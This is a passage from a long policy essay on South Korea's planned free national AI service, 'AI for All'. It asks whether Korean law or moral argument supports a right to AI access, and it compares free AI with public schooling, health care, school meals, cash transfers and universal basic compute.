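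The word "may" in Article 17-2 leaves the decision to the government, so the article permits a subsidy but doesn't entitle a citizen to one. Although it is the statute closest to the right Kim claimed, it covers targeted help, whereas AI for All, the policy he was defending, is for everyone.

The targeting is admittedly loose. According to DigitalToday, the draft decree's list of AI-vulnerable groups includes people with disabilities, people aged 65 and over, and those on or near basic livelihood benefits. It also includes job seekers, women who have interrupted their careers, farmers and fishers, and employees of smaller companies outside the Seoul area. Shin & Kim say the list is longer because people with little access to expensive, high-performance AI could fall behind. This worry is more precise than Kim's, and it fits a market in which basic chatbots are already free.

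But the draft also makes science and engineering personnel eligible for cost support, along with talent at universities outside the Seoul area. These groups are not the people most likely to go without AI. They may have been included because Article 17-2 is in the chapter on developing AI technology and fostering the industry. Subsidizing engineers brings the industry customers but does little for people who lack access to AI.

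The amended act does more for vulnerable groups' participation in policymaking. Article 3(5) requires the government to guarantee that participation and to take account of their views. A group that the government ignored could cite this provision, but its members could not use it to obtain an AI service.

The National Assembly passed the Digital Inclusion Act and the AI Basic Act on the same day in December 2024, and both came into force on the same day. Yang Seung-yub of the Korea Labor Institute describes the two laws in *한국 인공지능기본법의 내용과 사회보장제도 내 한계* (2025). Lawmakers raised the digital gap while debating the AI bill, but the Digital Inclusion Act is the law devoted to it. The act refers to "intelligent information technology" and never mentions AI by name, but this is probably a difference of vocabulary, since the Korean legal term covers technology that learns and reasons. The act mainly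 places duties on public bodies and businesses, such as training people and making kiosks accessible, and does not entitle individuals to a chatbot.

The bill for a Basic Act for the Realization of a Basic Society could in principle change this. Asia Business Daily lists its main contents as guaranteeing basic living rights, ensuring a right to receive care, guaranteeing housing and healthcare universally, and "bridging the artificial intelligence (AI) gap and strengthening capabilities". This summary describes care as a right, but AI only as a gap for the state to work on. Korean basic acts also tend to set out plans and responsibilities and leave individual entitlements to other statutes. Passing the bill might therefore not create an enforceable right to AI.

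The bill was not yet law when Kim wrote on 21 July. That day, the ruling-party lawmaker Park Ju-min said that the basic society must not stop at declarations and urged the Assembly to speed up the bill (Newspim [뉴스핌], 2026). Seoul Shinmun's *기본사회위원회 출범 100일* (2026) reported that the Presidential Commission on Basic Society was preparing a long-term plan for when the bill passed.

That commission has existed since 14 April 2026. President Lee chairs it, and its 43 members include the heads of 16 government agencies. A draft regulation (기본사회위원회의 설치 및 운영에 관한 규정안) provided for it separately from the bill, so it could start work without waiting for the Assembly to pass the bill. It deliberates on plans and coordinates ministries, but citizens can't apply to it for benefits. It intends to announce an implementation plan by the end of the year.

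In *국가 차원 ‘AI 기본사회’ 비전·실행계획 세우자* (2026), an opinion piece for the *Hankyoreh* newspaper, Yoo Jong-sung (유종성) writes that the government appears absorbed in AI while the blueprint for the basic society falls behind. Yoo, who directs an inequality research centre at Yonsei University, wants specific plans for basic income, basic capital and basic services, with tax reform to pay for them. Free AI could count as a basic service under such a plan, but it would not address his main concern, which is how to share the gains from an economy that needs less labour.

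### A refusal and a closure

Suppose a 68-year-old retired bus driver tries to register for AI for All once it is running. The operator rejects her and won't explain why.

She could complain to the operator under its terms of use, or take the dispute to a consumer agency. She would have more trouble enforcing the operator's promise to keep essential functions free, because the operator makes that promise to the government. Korean contract law allows two parties to give a third person a direct claim, so the ministry could make free access enforceable without a new statute by giving users such a claim in its agreements with operators.

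Suing the ministry would be difficult. Korean courts generally review an agency's refusal only if the applicant had a legal right to make the request, and none of the statutes above gives her a right to request this service. Her age puts her in one of the AI-vulnerable groups, but she would have a decision to challenge only if her local government ran a subsidy under Article 17-2. If it rejected her contrary to its own criteria, she could challenge the rejection as an abuse of discretion.

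The Constitutional Court hears complaints about the use of public power, or the failure to use it, and a company's rejection of a customer is normally neither. The customer could complain that the state had failed to act, but she would have to show that the Constitution imposes a specific duty to provide AI. The campaigners for low-floor buses lost on this point.

She would have a much stronger case if she were blind and the app didn't work with a screen reader. South Korea's law against disability discrimination would let her complain to the National Human Rights Commission and go to court. If the ministry itself had barred everyone over 65, she could invoke the constitutional guarantee of equality in Article 11. These legal rights only guarantee equal treatment in whatever service exists.

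Suppose a later government stops funding the programme and the service closes for everyone. She would no longer have an equality argument, because everyone would have lost the same thing. She could ask for a refund of any premium features she had paid for but not received. Korean law sometimes protects people who relied on an official assurance, but a nationwide policy announcement would rarely be enough, and Kim's post would not help her either. So a future government could lawfully end the free service, which a meaningful constitutional right ought to prevent.

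### The moral case for a right to free access

Access to AI could still be a moral right, whatever a Korean court would decide. The closest philosophical argument is about internet access. University of Birmingham philosopher Merten Reglitz argues in *The Human Right to Free Internet Access* (2020) that everyone has a moral human right to go online. People now speak, find information, organise and hold governments to account largely through the internet. Those without it have far fewer effective opportunities to do these things, so they can't exercise rights that everybody agrees they have. Reglitz concludes that access is necessary for a minimally decent life and that the state should provide it free to those who can't afford it.

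This form of argument would suit Kim better than his claim that AI determines opportunities, because Reglitz starts with accepted rights and asks what people need in order to use them.

Reglitz's argument is much weaker for AI than for the internet, though. Someone with no internet connection loses access to newspapers, government websites, job advertisements and most of her friends' conversations. Someone who is online but doesn't use a chatbot can still reach all of these, though sometimes more slowly. Unless public bodies come to rely on AI agents, the argument supports ensuring that everyone can get online more strongly than it supports a right to AI.

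It also supports a different policy from AI for All. Reglitz would have the state pay for people who can't afford access, while AI for All is free for the rich as well. By "free" he also means free from monitoring and censorship. People tell chatbots about their illnesses, debts and marriages, so a service that recorded these conversations for the state would not be free in his sense, even if it cost nothing.

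Critics deny that internet access is a human right. Vint Cerf, one of the engineers who designed the internet, argued in the *New York Times* in 2012 that technology enables rights and is not itself a right. People once needed a horse to make a living, he wrote, but the important right was the right to make a living. The philosopher Jesse Tomalty argued in *Philosophy Now* in 2017 that internet access can be very useful for exercising human rights without being necessary for them, so it need not be a human right itself.

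Tomalty's objection is a serious problem for a right to AI, because the many South Koreans who have never used generative AI still have their freedom of speech. Cerf's objection is less damaging than it looks. If people couldn't earn a living without a horse, and the state could easily have supplied horses, a right to earn a living might well have required it to do so. That duty would have ended when cars arrived. This suggests putting AI access in a statute, which the Assembly can revise as the technology changes, rather than in the constitution.

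There is also a small literature on a right to AI itself, but some of it uses the phrase to mean something very different from access. In *The Right to AI* (2025), Rashid Mushkani and colleagues argue that people and communities should take part in developing and governing the AI systems that shape their lives. Many Korean civic groups are more worried about people's lack of say over such systems than about access.

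### Rights against decisions by AI

Someone judged by an AI system needs to know that it was used, as well as an explanation and a way to correct mistakes, and in some cases she should be able to refuse its use. Moon Geun-young, who chairs the Green Party's science and technology committee, uses hiring as an example in *"내가 떨어진 이유가 AI 때문?"* (2026), an article for the news site *Pressian*. In a labour ministry survey of South Korea's 500 largest companies by revenue, 21.7 per cent of the 396 that responded were using AI tools to recruit. The law on hiring procedures does not require companies to tell applicants this, so a rejected applicant may never learn that there was an AI judgment she could contest.

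Chang makes a similar complaint about the AI Basic Act. She says the science ministry led the drafting without civil society, and nobody consulted the National Human Rights Commission on the provisions for assessing AI's effect on basic rights. The ministry and its agencies now review those assessments in private. She thinks AI policy should be social policy as well as industrial policy.

Koreans have some rights against AI decisions. The AI Basic Act requires operators of high-impact AI to provide a "meaningful explanation" of outcomes, according to the law firm Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026). The act also contains the principle that people affected by AI should receive clear and meaningful explanations, according to a summary from NYCU, a Taiwanese university. Article 37-2 of the Personal Information Protection Act goes further by allowing people to refuse a fully automated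 decision that significantly affects their rights or duties, and to ask for an explanation.

But the right to refuse an automated decision under Article 37-2 has large exceptions. It doesn't apply if the person consented to the decision or if the decision was necessary for a contract, and a company can avoid the article altogether by having an employee make the final choice. The article also excludes automatic decisions by government agencies, as the text in Chambers' *A Blueprint for AI Governance* shows. A separate law on public administration allows agencies to make fully automated decisions where they have no discretion. So if a fully automated government system wrongly refuses someone a benefit, she can appeal in the ordinary way, but Article 37-2 does not let her insist on a human decision first.

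Yang is especially concerned about welfare. Agencies already hold detailed records of people's work and finances, and could use AI to choose who gets a benefit or to detect fraud. Biased training data could then cost people money they live on. The EU's AI Act explicitly classifies such systems as high-risk. The Korean act's category of decisions about public services probably covers them, but Yang finds that category too abstract for anyone to know what to prepare for. He adds that operators need only *try* to assess the effect on basic rights, and that a user who objects to the use of AI may have to give up the service.

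Enforcement is light as well. The Korean act bans no uses of AI and has lower fines than the EU's, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *South Korea’s New AI Framework Act*. The maximum administrative fine under the Korean act is 30 million won, a small amount for a large employer. When the government published its draft decree in November 2025, some critics called the regime "effectively unregulated" and others called it "detrimental to competitiveness", as Lee (2025) reported in *Draft decree for AI Basic Act spark backlash over limited scope*.

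The government has been open about wanting as little regulation as possible, and planned a guidance period of at least a year before imposing fines. At the meeting with civic groups, Yoo Jae-yeon said that civil society could become "a key partner" and promised an online platform for public discussion. In August 2026 the government issued AI ethics principles (대한민국 인공지능 윤리원칙) for everyone who develops or uses AI. On 6 November, the National AI Strategy Committee adopted a framework for future AI legislation centred on the AI Basic Act, as Park (박, 2026) reports in *기본법 우선 등 'AI 입법 프레임워크' 나왔다…AI전략위, 7개 TF 신설*. The committee's vice-chair, Ha Jung-woo, said that consistent laws would let companies plan and citizens feel safe, according to Cho Byeo-ri.

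There is a reasonable case for starting gently, since companies need time to learn a new law and the government can tighten it later. But none of these answers gives a rejected applicant new recourse. A discussion platform might improve the next law without reopening her case, and ethics principles don't bind the employer. Lawmakers have begun to respond. According to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill amending AI Basic Act to establish human rights protections* (2026), a bill to add human rights protections and a ban on discrimination to the act reached the Assembly on 20 July, the day before Kim's post.

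Rights of this kind would have a much stronger basis in the Constitution than a right to AI. Informational self-determination has been a recognised basic right since 2005, and the Constitution already guarantees equality. Both limit what others may do to a person, and courts can enforce such limits far more easily than a demand for a new service. Strengthening these rights would also cost the state less than providing a chatbot for the whole country, although it would restrict the companies and agencies that use AI.

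## The comparison with primary schooling and public health

Even if Koreans had an enforceable right of access to AI, the state could satisfy it without making AI free, by capping prices or paying only for people who can't afford a subscription. Kim needs a further reason for giving everyone free AI, and his comparison with primary education and public health seems to supply one. In Financial News's translation, he writes that the state provides both "because they are basic rights" and not for profit.

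Primary schools lose money, and nobody counts this as a failure, because children have a right to schooling. If people have the same kind of right to AI, then losing money is no objection to free AI either. But a service can be unprofitable without being free. A public swimming pool may lose money every year and still sell tickets, and tenants in South Korea's public housing pay rent. Kim's readers can easily miss this difference, because primary school, his best example, is both unprofitable and free.

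Public health is a less helpful example, because Korea treats health care as something everyone must be able to get but still charges most people for it. Children get their standard vaccinations free, but patients generally pay a fifth of the insured cost of a hospital stay and at least 30 per cent of the cost of an outpatient visit. The insurance has not covered personal carers in nursing hospitals. The health ministry held a hearing on including them a week after the aide's post, according to *'간병 급여화 추진하겠다'는 정부, 그런데 '사적 간병'과 큰 차이 없다?* (Kim Jong-myung, 김종명, 2026).

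Even free schooling has limits. In April 2012 the Constitutional Court allowed schools to charge parents part of the cost of middle-school lunches because it considered meals not essential to compulsory education. Four months later it struck down the fees that middle schools collected towards their running costs. Someone would have to make similar decisions about free AI, such as whether it includes making videos or only answering questions.

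### Why states don't charge for schooling and vaccines

Other people benefit when a child gets a measles vaccine, because she is less likely to infect them. They also benefit when she learns to read, since she will one day vote and work alongside them. Parents who had to pay for vaccines and schooling would think mainly of their own child, and some would buy less than is good for everyone.

Kim seems to have a similar benefit in mind for AI. Choi quotes him as writing that AI is not something a person can simply buy, and that society has to build it together. President Lee was more specific at a Cabinet meeting on 1 December 2026, saying that the service would become cleverer the more people used it and suggesting a "data dividend" to reward them, as Song (송, 2026) reports in *대국민 AI 서비스 '모두의 AI' 15일 출시…'유료 버전의 90% 성능 도달'*. Jung Hyun-jung also argues in the column *'모두의 AI'는 국민이 만든다* (2026)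 that the programme's success depends on how actively people use and help improve it.

Users probably do benefit one another in this way, but the company that runs the chatbot benefits too, which is partly why free commercial chatbots exist. A clinic, by contrast, earns nothing from the infections it prevents among strangers. The benefit to other users also depends on what people type. A nurse who corrects a wrong answer about a drug may help thousands of later users, while another request for a birthday poem probably helps nobody else. A dividend that grew with use would reward both and encourage people to run up computing costs.

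Free schooling also protects children, who can't pay for school or enrol themselves. That is why the state makes it compulsory as well as free. Most people who will use AI for All are adults who can decide whether they want a chatbot. The comparison fits children better, but it supports teaching them to use AI at school. In Jung Hyun-jung's report, the science minister compared AI to the alphabet and arithmetic, which are also skills that schools teach.

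The closest adult parallel is someone who doesn't know she is entitled to a benefit. The public-service agents are meant to alert her in advance and check whether she qualifies, according to Ahn (안, 2026), in *전국민 제공 '모두의 AI' 9월 베타·12월 서비스⋯"10여개社 경쟁할 듯"*. A fee would defeat the purpose, since she would have to pay before learning whether she could claim anything.

Even a small price can put off many people. In *Free Distribution or Cost-Sharing?* (2010), the economists Jessica Cohen and Pascaline Dupas described an experiment in Kenya in which clinics offered pregnant women mosquito nets at randomly chosen prices. Raising the price from zero to 60 US cents reduced the share of women who took a net by 60 percentage points. Women who had paid were no more likely to use their nets than women who had got them free. Kim Won-bae reports that Lee raised a similar worry about AI, saying that many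 people who get used to a free service may leave once they have to pay.

But prices also discourage use that isn't worth its cost. In the RAND Health Insurance Experiment, which assigned American families to different insurance plans in the 1970s, people with free care used considerably more than people who paid part of the bill. On average they were hardly any healthier, although poor people with high blood pressure did benefit. AI is more like medical care in general than like mosquito nets, because some of its uses are valuable and many are trivial.

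Basic chatbots are already free, so AI for All can reduce underuse only of better ones. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, seems to accept this. Song reports that he told the December Cabinet meeting that matching the free versions would have no merit, and that AI for All had reached 90 per cent of the performance of paid foreign services.

Free provision can also treat citizens as equals. When a surgeon's child and a cleaner's child attend the same free school, neither is treated as a customer or a charity case. This is a good reason to make the public-service agents free, because everybody has to deal with the same state. The chatbots will be less of a shared institution. Kim Dong-won (김동원, 2026) reports in *SKT는 전화, 카카오는 카톡, KT는 TV…'모두의 AI' 15일 출시* that SK Telecom will offer its service through phone calls and texts, Kakao through its messaging app, and KT through television and property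 and shopping information. The surgeon may well keep paying for an American model. But rich Koreans also buy private tutoring, and few people think primary schools should charge fees for that reason.

### How AI differs from a school place or a vaccine

Supporters of free AI sometimes call it a public good. The programme of a bioethics conference held in Seoul in June 2026 lists a talk by a law professor, Choi Kyung-suk, on whether AI is one. In economics, a public good is something that one person can use without leaving less for others, and that nobody can be stopped from using. A lighthouse is the textbook example. A chatbot meets neither condition, because each answer uses processors that could be serving someone else, and an operator can close a user's account. Ahn reports that the government is lending the operators at most 512 advanced processors in total in 2026.

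Teachers' time and vaccine doses are limited too, so scarcity alone doesn't undermine Kim's comparison. The bigger problem is that a child needs one school place and a fixed number of injections, whereas a person's use of AI has no natural limit. If one user in 100 ran agents all day and needed 1,000 times as much computing as each of the others, that user would account for about 91 per cent of the total. If the service were free and unlimited, most of the public money could go to a few heavy users, who on current usage figures are more likely to be young office workers than pensioners.

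The quality of AI also changes much faster. Somebody who learned long division in 1990 can still use it, but an AI service that was good in January may look poor by summer. A right to free AI therefore needs a standard that changes over time. Bae's comparison with paid foreign services would provide one, but it would commit South Korea to keeping up with companies it does not control. The government could more easily check a standard based on tasks, such as whether an agent can complete a benefit application correctly.

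Private companies will run AI for All, much as private clinics give free vaccinations and private foundations run many publicly funded schools. The difficulty is what the companies stand to gain. An AI operator that sells premium features has a reason to leave users of its free service wanting more, whereas a clinic has no reason to make a free measles vaccine slightly worse.

### Food and housing

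South Korea accepts rights to food and housing, which people need more urgently than AI, but it doesn't provide them free to everyone. In 1990 it joined the International Covenant on Economic, Social and Cultural Rights, which recognises rights to adequate food and housing, and a 2015 statute, the Framework Act on Residence, gives Koreans a right to decent housing. The state gives poor households cash and help with rent, builds some cheaper housing, and expects everyone else to pay their own way. People who can easily afford groceries can't reasonably say that having to pay for them violates their rights.

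A right to food requires that everyone can get enough of it. The state can give free food or cash to people with no money, but people with salaries only need prices they can afford without giving up other necessities. A similar right to AI would require the state to keep AI affordable for everyone and make it free for some people. To justify free AI for all, Kim would need the reasons for making schools and vaccines free, which apply much better to the public-service agents than to the chatbot.

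Free AI would cost far less than free food and housing, but a low cost doesn't make it a right. Other governments have not gone as far. Jang Yu-mi (장유미, 2026), in *"해외 정부와 다르다"…AI G3 노린 韓, 전국민 무료 AI 내세운 까닭은*, contrasts South Korea's offer of unlimited use for everybody with major countries' efforts to guide people through official procedures, support civil servants' work and expand computing infrastructure.

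### A service for everyone or help for some

The government has to decide who gets help and, separately, what kind of help they get. AI for All offers everyone a service from three chosen operators. Kim Won-bae suggests changing both. Under this proposal, the state could help people use AI tools already on the market and direct specialised support to vulnerable groups, while ordinary users choose among competing private services.

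Vouchers would let users choose an AI tool and switch if they were dissatisfied. But ChatGPT is by far the most popular chatbot in South Korea, so unrestricted vouchers would send a lot of public money to an American company and do little to increase demand for Korean AI. Edaily's (이데일리) *'모두의 AI' 15일 출격…바우처·데이터 배당 검토* (2026) reports that the government is considering vouchers as an addition to AI for All, to make the operators compete and bring in users.

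Whether everyone or only some people receive support has a larger effect on the cost. For example, a voucher worth 10,000 won a month would cost about 6.1 trillion won a year if all 51 million people in the country received and spent it. Giving it only to the fifth of the population with the poorest access would cost about 1.2 trillion won, and part of the difference could pay for teaching.

### When narrowing gaps is worth the money

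Kim also makes a cost-benefit argument that doesn't depend on rights. According to NewsTomato, he argues that narrowing gaps is worth doing if the benefit exceeds the public cost, even if the service never supports itself. He had described the gaps in June 2026 at a debate hosted by the Kwanhun Club, a journalists' association, where he said the country was getting richer while some citizens were drifting away from its growth (Moon Jang-won [문장원], 2026, *김용범 "국가 부유해지는데 일부 국민, 성장서 멀어져"*).

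This is a sensible test, and many public services would pass it without recovering their cost. But it can conflict with the comparison with schooling. Suppose that providing AI costs 100 per person. A fifth of the population had no good AI before and gains 300 each, while everyone else gains 20. The average gain is 0.2 × 300 + 0.8 × 20 = 76, which is less than the cost. The table shows the totals for 1,000 people.

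| Policy | People served | Cost | Gain | Gain minus cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Provide AI to everyone | 1,000 | 100,000 | 76,000 | −24,000 |
| Provide AI to those who gain most | 200 | 20,000 | 60,000 | +40,000 |

By Kim's cost-benefit test, the state should serve the 200 people and leave out the other 800. That programme would still pass if finding the 200 cost less than 40,000. But if AI is like primary schooling, the state has to serve all 1,000, because a child doesn't lose her right to a school place by learning little there. The two arguments would also conflict over a disabled user who needed an agent that cost 500 to provide and was worth 400 to her. The cost-benefit test would exclude her, even though a right should prevent that.

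Kim's wording makes the test even harder for universal provision to pass. He counts the benefit of *narrowing gaps*, and a gain of 20 for someone already well off doesn't narrow any gap. On that reading, the average benefit is only 60.

The example is unfair to AI in one respect, because it assumes that everyone costs the same to serve. The cost of AI depends largely on use, and people who gain little from it may rarely use it. If each of the 800 costs only 5, serving everyone costs 24,000 and produces a gain of 76,000. Universal provision then passes easily, and including the 800 is worthwhile in itself.

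This is probably Kim's best hope of reconciling his two arguments, but it depends on who the heavy users are. If they are well-paid people who would otherwise buy a subscription, the state will spend a lot giving them what they would have had anyway. In a *Chosun Ilbo* column, *「にわか成金」になった韓国政府*, Kim Jung-hoon (2026) makes a similar complaint about free tuition at regional national universities. At nine of them, the average student was charged 4.3 million won last year but received 3.1 million in scholarships, so free tuition saves the average student only about 100,000 won a month. A fair estimate of the benefits of AI for All would likewise count only what it adds to the AI people already use.

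### Lessons from free school meals

South Koreans have argued about universal provision before, most famously over school lunches. In 2010 Seoul's city council voted to make lunch free for all primary pupils and, later, middle-school pupils. The mayor, Oh Se-hoon, wanted to limit free lunches to the poorer half of pupils. Opponents of universal meals asked why taxpayers should feed the grandson of Samsung's chairman. Oh put the matter to a referendum in August 2011 and said he would resign if it failed. Turnout was 25.7 per cent, short of the third needed for a valid result, and he resigned.

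Supporters of universal meals relied heavily on stigma, saying that children who had to prove their poverty ate *nunchitbap* (눈칫밥), food eaten while worrying about what others think. Their evidence was mostly personal testimony, and opponents answered that parents could apply through a welfare office without classmates finding out. Stigma is a weaker reason for universal access to AI, because people don't have to line up in front of classmates to use a chatbot. It could matter if the state gave poor people a separate app with a recognisable name.

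Means-testing also costs money. When South Korea introduced a child allowance in 2018, it excluded the richest 10 per cent of families and so had to check the income and assets of the rest. The Korea Institute for Health and Social Affairs had estimated that these checks would cost between 77 billion and 115 billion won a year. The National Assembly soon dropped the test, and all children under six qualified from January 2019. AI probably costs much less per person than the allowance, which was 100,000 won a month, so an elaborate test would be even harder to justify. But the state could target AI access cheaply by age or existing benefit records.

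The best evidence for universality concerns political support, since a programme that serves most families is evidently hard even for its opponents to abolish. In 2015 the governor of South Gyeongsang Province, Hong Joon-pyo, withdrew funding for universal school meals, and more than 200,000 pupils had to start paying. Parents protested, and the province resumed its funding the following year. Oh, who had once opposed universal free meals, returned as mayor of Seoul in 2021, and the city later extended them to kindergartens.

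The same popularity can protect a bad programme. Kim Jung-hoon makes this point about the rural basic income, which pays 150,000 won a month to residents of selected counties, whatever their income. It began as a pilot in seven counties, and the government promised to evaluate it before deciding its future. But it is due to reach 35 of the 69 counties with shrinking populations in 2027, and Kim expects the other 34 to demand it too.

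Kim Yong-beom argues for including everyone on the grounds that free AI will build demand for Korean models. Office workers matter most to that demand because they use AI heavily and might later pay for more, whereas a right is most valuable to people who have no AI. School meals show that a universal service can create a market. Many campaigners wanted the lunches to use organic and low-pesticide produce, and schools became one of the main buyers of it. When the pandemic closed schools in the spring of 2020, farmers who supplied them had nowhere to sell their vegetables.

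## A guaranteed minimum of computing instead of cash

Kim would guarantee every citizen a minimum of computing, in the form of AI use, rather than cash. He thinks cash helps people consume while computing helps them produce, so he compares the policy to giving everyone a fishing rod.

### The case for cash

Economists usually start by presuming that giving people cash is better than giving them a free service. Suppose an AI service costs the state 10,000 won a month for each person. Someone who was going to pay 10,000 won for it anyway gains as much from the free service as from the money. Someone who would pay no more than 4,000 won would rather have the cash, because the state's 10,000 won makes her at most 4,000 won better off when spent on the service. Cash suits both, since anyone who wants AI can buy a subscription with it.

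Most Korean AI users either can't afford paid AI or don't think it's worth the price. Only about 2 million of the roughly 23 million users pay, according to Edaily. If the government gave the other 21 million cash, most of them would probably spend it on something else.

The presumption is weaker when the state can supply something far more cheaply than people can buy it. In August 2026 a science ministry official estimated that renting processors for one team in the national model-building project would cost about 40 billion won for six months (Ahn, *'국가대표 AI' 3개팀 GPU 지원에 1200억*, 2026). Each team was to get about 1,000 of Nvidia's B200 chips (Han Jeong-ho [한정호], *'국가대표 AI' 3파전 돌입…정예팀에 B200 3천장 푼다*, 2026), so one chip costs roughly 6.7 million won a month. At that price, the 512 chips the government is lending to AI for All would cost about 3.4 billion won a month, or 67 won for each of the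 country's 51 million residents.

Nobody could buy a useful AI service with 67 won a month. Pooled, the same money pays for a service that millions can use, mainly because most people aren't using it at any given moment. The operators also spend their own money on the service, and the government plans to lease many more chips in 2027. But on these figures the computing is worth so little money that it is a poor substitute for cash welfare.

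A benefit in kind can also reach the right people without a means test. Albert Nichols and Richard Zeckhauser pointed out in *Targeting Transfers through Restrictions on Recipients* (1982) that if a benefit is plain enough, people who can afford something better won't bother to claim it. A basic Korean chatbot might work this way if well-paid professionals kept their American subscriptions. But the government wants more than a basic service. The science minister, Bae Kyung-hoon, told a meeting of the project's partners in September that the service would fail unless it stood out from foreign AI, and that citizens must say "wow", according to Money Today's *Everyone's AI must differentiate from foreign AI* (2026). The better the free service is, the more of its computing will go to people who would otherwise have paid.

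In *Transfers in Cash and In-Kind* (2008), a review of the research, Janet Currie and Firouz Gahvari concluded that paternalism is one of the main reasons governments provide benefits in kind, meaning that taxpayers or officials care what recipients do with the help. Kim's remark about consuming and producing is paternalistic in this sense. He would rather give people something they can work with, even if some would choose the money.

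### Whether cash is for consuming and computing for producing

People often use cash to produce things. In northern Uganda, the government gave unsupervised grants worth about $382 a person to groups of young adults who had submitted plans to learn a trade. Christopher Blattman, Nathan Fiala and Sebastian Martinez (2014) found in *Generating Skilled Self-Employment in Developing Countries* that the recipients spent most of the money on tools and materials. Four years later, they earned 38 per cent more than similar people who had not received a grant, though a later study found that the earnings of those without grants had caught up after nine years.

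An experiment in Ghana gives Kim's distinction more support. Marcel Fafchamps and colleagues gave owners of very small businesses either cash or goods (equipment and stock) of the same value (*Microenterprise Growth and the Flypaper Effect*, 2014). The women's profits rose only if they received goods, and even then the poorest businesses gained almost nothing. The difference was less clear for men. The researchers linked the result partly to self-control, because cash is easier to spend on daily needs. But the owners chose goods that suited their businesses, whereas Kim's minimum would give everybody the same thing.

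Unconditional cash in a rich country looks more like what Kim has in mind. *The Employment Effects of a Guaranteed Income* (Vivalt et al., 2024) studied 1,000 low-income Americans who received $1,000 a month for three years. On average they worked over an hour less each week than a comparison group, with no significant increase in education or training. So "cash helps people consume" is a fair description of some cash programmes, depending on who gets the money and how.

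The other half of the distinction is weaker. Aaron Chatterji and colleagues (2025), in *How People Use ChatGPT*, found that by mid-2025 more than 70 per cent of messages on consumer accounts were unrelated to work. Not all of these messages were leisure, since many people wanted practical advice or information, and games and role play made up less than 1 per cent. A father who gets help planning a week of meals produces something useful, though nobody pays him for it. But if that counts as production, then a cash payment spent on a rice cooker also supports production.

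Computing looks most like a production cost to people who work for themselves. In the column *디지털 월세의 시대, 일할 권리에 임대료가 붙었다* (2026), Lee Kwang-jae (이광재), who chairs the National Assembly's budget committee, lists monthly charges for an AI assistant, cloud storage, design software and video meetings. Each is a few tens of thousands of won, and together they can equal the rent on a room. Lee calls this rent on the right to work. The complaint is sympathetic, but AI is only one of the charges, and cash would help with all of them.

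The fishing rod comparison also fits raw processing power better than it fits a chatbot. People can use processing power to train a model or build a new service, whereas a chatbot that writes a cover letter hands them a finished product, which is closer to a fish. The government gives away some processing power too, but only to organisations that apply for it. Choi Hyo-kyung (최효경, 2026), in *최신 엔비디아 B300 GPU 480장 산·학·연에 '첫' 지원*, describes a trial that offered 480 of Nvidia's newer B300 chips to small firms, start-ups, universities and research institutes. Each project could use between 8 and 32 of them free for 43 days. Kim hopes that more people will take part in making AI, and a larger version of this trial would help more with that than a free chatbot would.

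### Related proposals

The best-known alternative is a basic income. *인공지능과 기본소득*, a presentation from South Korea's Software Policy and Research Institute, defines it as a fixed sum that the state pays to every individual without conditions. In one of its examples, three people with incomes of 0, 200 and 800 each receive 30, funded by a 9 per cent income tax. The poorest person gains 30 overall, the middle one gains 12 and the richest loses 42. Paying the rich is harmless because the tax takes back more than they receive. Unlimited free AI is harder to balance in this way, because heavy users receive far more of it and income tax doesn't depend on AI use.

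South Korea's prime minister, Kim Min-seok, told a World Economic Forum meeting in June 2026 that the government was considering linking the wealth AI creates to basic income, according to Financial News' *Prime Minister Kim Says He Is Considering Linking AI-Generated Wealth* (2026). He called it "one idea" and proposed experiments. Four weeks later, Kim Yong-beom contrasted computing with cash, so the government was evidently considering both.

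Universal basic services are closer to Kim Yong-beom's plan, because people can use a service but can't turn it into money. A group at University College London proposed them for Britain in *Social Prosperity for the Future* (2017). The free services included local transport, food for people who need it, and basic phone and internet service, and AI would fit easily on that list.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, suggested "universal basic compute" on the *All-In* podcast in May 2024. Everyone would get a share of the computing behind a future AI model, and could use it, sell it or donate it, for example to cancer research. Altman and Kim both talk about productivity, but Kim's distinction between computing and cash only holds if people can't sell their minimum. Under Altman's plan, a retired man who never uses AI could sell his share to a film studio every month, and for him the policy would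 be a cash payment whose size depended on the price of computing.

A ban on selling is wasteful in one way, because the retired man gets nothing from his share, but a pooled service doesn't have to reserve computing for him. If millions of people who hardly use AI could sell their shares, the operators would have to pay for computing that they don't have to supply now.

Bae suggested in July 2026 that people could earn their AI use. According to Park Jong-jin (박종진, 2026), in *배경훈 부총리 “모두의 AI로 'AI 강국' 실현”…토큰·수익 환원 제안*, Bae expects every citizen to have an AI agent one day. If an agent's activities made a contribution recognised as valuable, its owner would receive points or credits for AI services, which would circulate in a new "token economy". Tokens here are rewards, not units of text. According to the headline, Bae also proposed returning revenue to the public. Asia Business Daily's *AI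 Must Cut Welfare Costs* reports that SK Group chairman Chey Tae-won had called for a token economy experiment a week earlier. SK has a commercial interest in the idea because it sells AI memory chips and its telecoms company now runs one of the AI for All services.

Rewards for contributing could encourage people to correct errors or share useful data. But they can't provide a minimum, because someone who contributes nothing would earn nothing. The people most likely to have a productive agent are also those who already know how to use one. Bae's credits would make sense as an addition to Kim's guarantee but would be a bad replacement for it.

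Kim's own "national dividend" of May 2026 had a different justification. He argued that the whole nation had built the industrial base behind the AI boom over half a century, so part of the gains should return to all citizens. Asia Business Daily's *We Must Discuss the Principle of a National Dividend* (2026) lists the forms he considered, including start-up capital for young people, a rural basic income, support for artists, larger pensions and an education account. He chose none of them, and compared the question with Norway's decision to save its oil revenue in a public fund. By this argument, citizens have already earned a share, whereas the computing he offered in July was meant to help them produce something in future.

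The dividend also depends on excess tax revenue, which may disappear. Kim himself wrote that the idea would be hollow without it, and the presidential office called his post a personal opinion, according to Financial News' *Kim Yong-beom Calls for Sharing AI Gains Through a Universal Citizen Dividend* (2026). The government has since planned a Future Response Fund to save excess revenue from the chip boom. *2026년 하반기 경제성장전략* (2026), from the Korea Development Institute (KDI), says the fund will invest in young people, skills, the regions and high-tech industry. This resembles some of Kim's suggestions but doesn't give each citizen a share.

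| Proposal | What a person gets | Who gets it | Can they sell or save it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic income | A fixed sum of money | Everyone | They can save it or spend it on anything |
| Universal basic services | Use of essential services | Everyone, or everyone who needs them | No |
| Altman's universal basic compute | A share of an AI model's computing | Everyone | They can sell it or give it away |
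| Bae's credits | Credit for AI services | People whose use or contributions earn it | Undecided |
| Kim's national dividend | Undecided, from pensions to education accounts | All citizens in principle | Depends on the form |
| Kim's computing minimum | Use of AI | Every citizen | No, if it takes the form of AI for All |

### How much each person could have

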